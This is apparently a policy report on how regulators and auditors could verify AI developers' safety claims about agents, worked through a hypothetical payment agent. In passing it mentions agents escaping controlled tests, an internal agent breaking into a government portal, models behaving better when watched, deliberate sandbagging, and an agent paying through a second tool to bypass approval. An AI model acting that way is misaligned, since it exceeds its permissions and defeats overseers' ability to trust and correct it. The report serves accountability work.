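In October 2026 the FTC confirmed it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The demands reportedly included documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*; Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). Axios later reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

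The FTC could subpoena test logs and emails that staff wrote at the time, and check the claims in a system card against them. Outside researchers usually lack this second source of evidence. But the public may never see those documents, and an investigation is not evidence that a company lied. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It more often obtains an order against the company, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach.

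On August 3, 2026, fifteen state attorneys general sent Altman a letter about the attack on Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They said OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, and told it to preserve eleven categories of material, including anything about earlier intrusions and its own public statements. Destroying such records could bring penalties in a later lawsuit. In late September, California served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the same attack, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

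In November, the California Attorney General's Office filed a lawsuit. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. These are still only allegations, but if the case goes to trial, a court may have to decide whether a developer's description of its own safety process was misleading.

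The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can also rest on a breach of another law. Prosecutors may find these older laws easier to use because they do not require a risk of 50 deaths. Florida had taken a similar route in June. It sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT on grounds including deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

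### Whether federal action has displaced the state laws

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the order targets laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". But an executive order can't override state law. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and none appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act so far. New York completed its amendments to the RAISE Act three months after the order.

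The White House Accord has not replaced the state laws either, because it creates no regulatory requirements. Its signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did so, it could override the state laws, and SB 53 explicitly does not apply where federal law overrides it. California can also let developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents if it is at least as strict as the state's own.

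In December 2025, xAI sued to block a California law, separate from SB 53, that requires developers to describe their training data. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). California answered that the law requires only factual and commercial information and no trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). The case has since gone to appeal, and the Open Markets Institute, which supports California's side, thinks the outcome could influence transparency laws well beyond the state. A broad ruling for xAI could weaken SB 53's reporting duties but would be less likely to affect bans on false statements.

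### The case against compulsory disclosure

One objection to these laws is their cost. Hochul wrote that New York's original bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and a company that doesn't know what a law requires may spend heavily on lawyers to be safe. Legislators have mostly responded by exempting smaller companies. This spares a ten-person startup a burden it might handle badly, but also leaves out many of the companies that publish least about their agents.

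A detailed account of a safeguard can also help someone defeat it, so California and the EU allow redactions and have sensitive reports sent to officials in confidence. Withholding the wording of an attack that still works is reasonable, but the more a regulator receives in confidence, the more the public has to trust it to check what it receives. The FDA has never imposed a fine for missing trial results, which is a reason not to assume that regulators will check.

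Compulsory forms can also lead to box-ticking. For developers below the revenue threshold, SB 53's transparency report has seven items: a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A company could fill in all seven without mentioning any safety tests. Similarly, in the experiment with ARRIVE checklists, authors mostly added details that were easy to supply.

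The most serious objection is that liability can make companies less candid. A contributor to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that if any statement about catastrophic risk might later count as misleading, companies are safest avoiding the subject. Developers could still publish the summaries the law requires but stop giving interviews, writing blog posts or sharing preliminary findings. The public might then lose quick early explanations such as the one Anthropic gave of Claude's break-ins and later corrected.

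The letter from the fifteen attorneys general gives this objection some support. They quoted OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack in their list of records to preserve, and they told the company to stop the kind of evaluation it described. Another company's lawyers could read the letter and advise their client to publish fewer details about an incident.

On the other hand, OpenAI published 19 incident reports in the months after it received the letter. The threat of lawsuits did not stop it from disclosing incidents, but it was under heavy public pressure, so this doesn't prove that liability has no effect. SB 53's good-faith exception should also protect a developer that makes a reasonable mistake and corrects it, but it does not cover the underlying conduct. A developer that accurately reports a serious failure can still be sued over the failure itself. If it had never looked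 for the failure, it might have had nothing to report.

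## What verification of agent disclosures would require

Suppose Quillpay's maker drops its €500 threshold and publishes a simpler claim, "The agent asks for approval before every payment." A regulator could punish the company later if the claim proved false, but no current law requires anyone to check it before customers rely on it. A scheme to check it beforehand would need eight steps, each meant to address a failure that has already occurred in medicine, factory audits or AI.

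| Step | Failure it addresses | Use for AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A precise claim | Statements that no test could disprove | Some product pages and system cards |
| 2. A test plan registered in advance, with changes logged | Outcome switching | A few research studies |
| 3. A full list of tests, including abandoned ones | Publishing only the good results | Rare, and mainly among researchers |
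| 4. An identifier for the exact version | Testing one version and selling another | Partial, through dated model snapshots |
| 5. Auditor access to logs, staff and the running agent | False statements and sincere mistakes | Short exercises at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 6. Repeat tests after updates | Results that go out of date | Developers decide when to retest |
| 7. Public correction | Errors that stay in print | Change logs at OpenAI and Anthropic |
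| 8. A penalty that someone imposes | Rules that companies can ignore | Lawsuits and investigations, but no known fine |

No developer appears to have applied all eight to an agent, so nobody knows how well they would work together.

### A claim that could turn out to be false

The sentence about payments is less exact than it sounds, because an agent that asked for approval and then paid without waiting for an answer would satisfy it. A better version would be: "In version 4.2, with default settings, Quillpay sends no payment until a user at the customer has approved the recipient and the amount. This includes batches and recurring payments." A single unapproved payment would prove that version false. Rewriting a claim takes very little effort, and ambiguous wording was one of the main reasons most of the claims Chaudhury audited could not be verified.

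OpenAI and Anthropic publish model specs, which describe how their models should behave. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organisation GovAI, proposes that developers report how well their models follow each rule in their specs. A developer would publish a test result for every rule or explain why it has none, then add results from real use and a list of serious violations.

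Chan gives the example of OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, which covers sandboxes and avoiding actions that destroy data but does not clearly include a test of whether the model pauses for clarification or approval when it should. A report organised by rule would make that gap obvious.

Chan acknowledges that such reports could backfire, because a developer under pressure to show good results might make its rules vaguer or drop the difficult ones. The scores could also be hard to interpret. A model that follows a rule 95% of the time may be careless, or the rule may be very hard to teach. Quillpay's claim avoids this problem because it is a promise that something never happens.

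### Registering the test and listing every run

Quillpay's maker would next write down which version it will test, how many payments it will try, what counts as a failure, when it will stop and what result would make it withdraw the claim. It would then file this plan somewhere that records the date. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. They get full credit only if they also report whether they specified this evidence in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. A third party is the better choice when publishing the plan would help attackers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) goes further and asks whether a public, time-stamped plan existed before anyone built the test.

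AI research venues did not require registration as of October 2025, according to *Reproducibility* (2025). *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journals and conferences encourage or require it, and that reviewers ask researchers how many configurations they tried.

A developer could still run the test in secret before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.) The researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the datasets, configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds, and later ran the same analysis on six models released after that date. They could not have seen the results early because the models did not exist yet.

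Quillpay's maker builds the next version itself, so it could still run the test privately before release. But it could register a plan to run the same test on every release and publish every result. It would then learn of a bad result early from a private run, but would have no excuse to leave that result out.

The maker also needs to list every test it ran. Otherwise, it could repeat a test until the agent passed by chance and report only that result. An agent that makes an unapproved payment in 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

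*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a registered study of AI evaluation, shows that a complete record is feasible. The team logged 147 amendments to its plan, kept every negative result, and disclosed four defective runs that it had stopped and redone. That many amendments still leave researchers a lot of room for choice, so a useful log has to show which ones they made after seeing results.

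Proving that such a list is complete is harder. Testing software can number each run automatically, which would reveal a deleted one, but staff could run tests outside that software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking a company's use of computing power to find AI systems hidden from its auditors. That would probably not expose a few hundred hidden payment tests, because they use so little computing power. An auditor would have to rely on interviews, samples of logs and employees willing to speak up.

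### Tying the report to the agent in use

A study of 13 providers found none whose public documents tied a safety evaluation to the version customers were using. An identifier for an agent's version has to cover more than the model. Quillpay's maker could put the model snapshot, prompts, tools, permissions and approval settings in one file and publish the file's hash. Changing a single permission would change the hash. A customer could then compare the hash in the test report with the one in the product. If they differed, for example because the customer had switched a setting to "always allow", the customer would know that the test results might not apply.

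But the maker could display the old hash while running new software. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. A chip measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a secret key that the operator cannot copy, and outsiders can check the signature. Chan suggests using attestation to prove that a model's system prompt, its standing instructions from the developer, matches the published one. In July 2025, an unauthorised change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok model led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. xAI's August 2025 risk framework described no measures against such changes.

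Chan says developers could commit to introducing attestation, but warns that it might slow their systems down. Attestation would also confirm only that Quillpay is running the version its maker tested, so the signature would be valid even if that version skips approval for batches.

Outsiders can do a weaker check without the developer's help by sending a model the same prompts at intervals and looking for changes in the pattern of its answers. Brundage and colleagues mention stampr-AI, an early tool for this. Such a tool can detect a change but not identify what changed, and a change to Quillpay's payment software might not affect the model's answers at all.

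### What each kind of check would establish

| Check | What it could establish about Quillpay | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Whether the claim covers batches and fits the registered plan and results | Whether any of it is true |
| Product test | Whether this version holds back the payments that the tester tries | Rare faults and cases nobody tried |
| Log sample | How often approvals were missing in real use | Unlogged events and approvals that no person gave |
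| Internal inspection | Whether any part of the software can pay without approval, and whether staff left out bad results | Faults that the inspectors overlook and later changes |

Quillpay skips approval whenever it pays in batches, so a product test would reveal the fault the first time it included a batch payment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods instead of repeating the company's, which makes it more likely that an auditor will test one.

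Faults that appear only occasionally take many more trials to find. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably possible. For 300 trials, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. It is roughly 3/n, so 30 clean trials give a bound of about 10% and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

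A clean run of 300 trials therefore can't establish that Quillpay asks before *every* payment. A customer that makes 10,000 payments a year could still have up to about 100 unapproved ones. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A tester learns little more from 300 copies of the same invoice than from one, and 300 single payments provide no evidence about batches.

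Logs cover real payments, but a small sample can miss a rare failure. Suppose Quillpay made 200,000 payments last quarter, 40 of them without approval. A random sample of 3,000 would have only about a 45% chance of including one or more of those. For this claim, software could check all 200,000 by matching each payment on the customers' bank statements with an approval in Quillpay's log. The banks keep their own records, so a payment that Quillpay failed to log would still appear on the statements. An entry marked "approved" could still be false, as some ticks on surgical checklists were. If thousands of approvals came within a second of the request, an auditor should suspect that no person gave them.

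An internal inspection could reveal more about the approval step than any number of trials, because the step is ordinary software. An engineer who read the code would see that batches bypass it. Reading the code would not show whether the model resists prompt injection, so auditors would still depend on tests and logs to check that claim.

Models may also behave better when a task looks like a test. An approval step built into the payment software works either way, but a model trying to finish its task might pay another way, such as through a second tool without that step. Testers would need realistic invoices and supplier emails to see whether it does. Logs of real use largely avoid this problem, but they show a failure only after the money has gone. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors use access to a model's internal workings to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately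 underperforms on a test.

### How much auditors can see today

Some outside reviewers have begun to inspect AI companies' internal systems. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe the review that found gaps in how OpenAI monitors its agents. Over three weeks, they had access to OpenAI's code, internal documents and the instructions it gives its monitors, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a shorter account.

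In a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic, METR (2026) found several new vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The exercise is close to what a buyer needs because an outsider compared a public document with some of the systems it describes.

In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers say the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet Altman's commitment,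 but praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one pilot. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff and can request redactions. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report.

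Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. This is a serious restriction because an internal agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, in which a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. By December 4, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might not be able to reach a conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. If it hadn't, readers could have mistaken an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

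Readers of any audit need this kind of information. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer and colleagues propose a standard summary of who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Only 7 of the 20 evaluation reports they examined, all from 2023 to early 2025, specified the auditors' access and resources. Only 2 of 21 laws, standards and company policies called for reports to include this. An audit card for Quillpay could show buyers that the auditor had tried only single payments. But the card would be another disclosure that someone has to check, as *Audit Cards* acknowledges.

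Companies have a legitimate reason to restrict access, since an auditor could leak trade secrets or model weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. The company could then publish a summary and have the auditor confirm that it is fair. Secure hardware may eventually let an auditor test a model without the auditor seeing the weights or the company seeing the test questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors can.

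### Four levels of assurance and what they cost

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests through an API and the company's own statements | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice, or concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
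| 2. Moderate | Months | Samples of logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | Access to all models, staff and decisions | Most concealment | Highly sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

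The difference between the first two levels matters especially for disclosures because a level 1 auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. An audit would need to reach level 2 before it was likely to discover that Quillpay's maker had run 20 tests and published the best one. Buyers should therefore ask about an audit's level as well as its result.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 if significant investment began soon. The recent exercises don't fit the levels neatly. Rein and Kaufman saw code and interviewed staff, which is more than level 1 involves, but they had only three weeks and studied one monitoring system. Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost figures are rough. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research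 and Transluce, which have an interest in the growth of auditing.

These prices are for companies that build the most advanced models, and a ten-person agent company could not afford them. But checking one claim about payments is a much smaller job than assessing a company's protection against bioweapons or theft of its models. A tester with a dummy bank account could probably run 300 varied payments in a few days. Some smaller agent companies already pay for audits. In a pilot with a company called Coval, the assurance firm LRQA audited the voice agents of Krew, which works in loan servicing and collections. Both LRQA and Krew have a commercial interest in describing the pilot as a success.

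Another way to limit costs is to audit a random sample of vendors. Suppose 1,000 vendors each paid $20,000 a year into a fund. That would pay for 50 thorough audits a year at $400,000 each, so every vendor would have a 5% chance of being audited each year. Whether that is enough to keep vendors honest would depend on the penalty for false disclosures.

Quillpay also runs on another company's model, which its maker can't inspect. The maker can still take full responsibility for the approval step, because that step is in its own software. A claim about prompt injection depends partly on the model, so the maker would have to name the snapshot it tested and test again whenever the supplier changed the model. Chan suggests that companies building on other developers' models might publish their own specs, which could be more useful than the original developer's because they would cover the product's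 actual job. Quillpay's spec could include rules about batches of invoices, which OpenAI or Anthropic is unlikely to write.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The six companies in the White House Accord each hire their own auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for such contracts may start to approve whatever the client wants. They propose that payment should never depend on the audit's result, that lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and that people should have to wait before moving between auditor and client. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees can raise doubts about the firm's independence. AI auditors might struggle to stay under such a limit because there are few leading AI companies.

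Strict rules could also leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of advanced AI, and many experts own shares in the companies.

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which removes one source of pressure. But it still has a reason to stay on good terms, because it will need OpenAI's permission for a larger assessment it hopes to begin in early 2027. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy could pay instead, but they recommend more research before choosing one. The best evidence comes from the Gujarat experiment, which combined random assignment, central payment and repeat checks. Nobody appears to have tried that combination with AI companies.

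### Updates, corrections and penalties

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that good test results guarantee nothing after an update, so a clean audit of Quillpay 4.2 may mean little once version 4.3 is out. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a certificate to specify the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when any of these changes significantly. Quillpay's maker could rerun its 300 payments automatically whenever the hash changed, and call the auditor back only for changes to the approval code, payment tools or permissions.

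Experts have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new audit. If the threshold is too low, the auditor will never finish, and if it is too high, small updates could add up to a different product without triggering a new audit. None of the 20 reports in *Audit Cards* specified when its findings would expire.

If the maker discovers the batch fault in June, it should tell customers which versions had the fault and for how long, and keep the original claim visible beside the correction. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is reasonable for a fault that thieves could exploit, but it should have a deadline. The final report should also disclose that the earlier version failed, or buyers will see only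 the clean result.

The last step is a penalty that companies expect someone to enforce. The FDA's experience with missing trial results suggests starting with a letter that identifies the problem and sets a deadline, since most sponsors that received one complied within weeks. Quillpay's maker might then have to refund unapproved payments, and later lose its certificate or government contracts. The harshest penalties should be for hiding a fault or failing to correct it, because companies that expect punishment for every fault they find have a reason to stop looking for faults.

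Auditors need to face penalties too. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Most of this could be tested before any government required it. An insurer or public agency that deals with 200 agent vendors could assign and pay auditors for a random half, let the other half hire their own, and have a second team repeat some of the tests in both groups.
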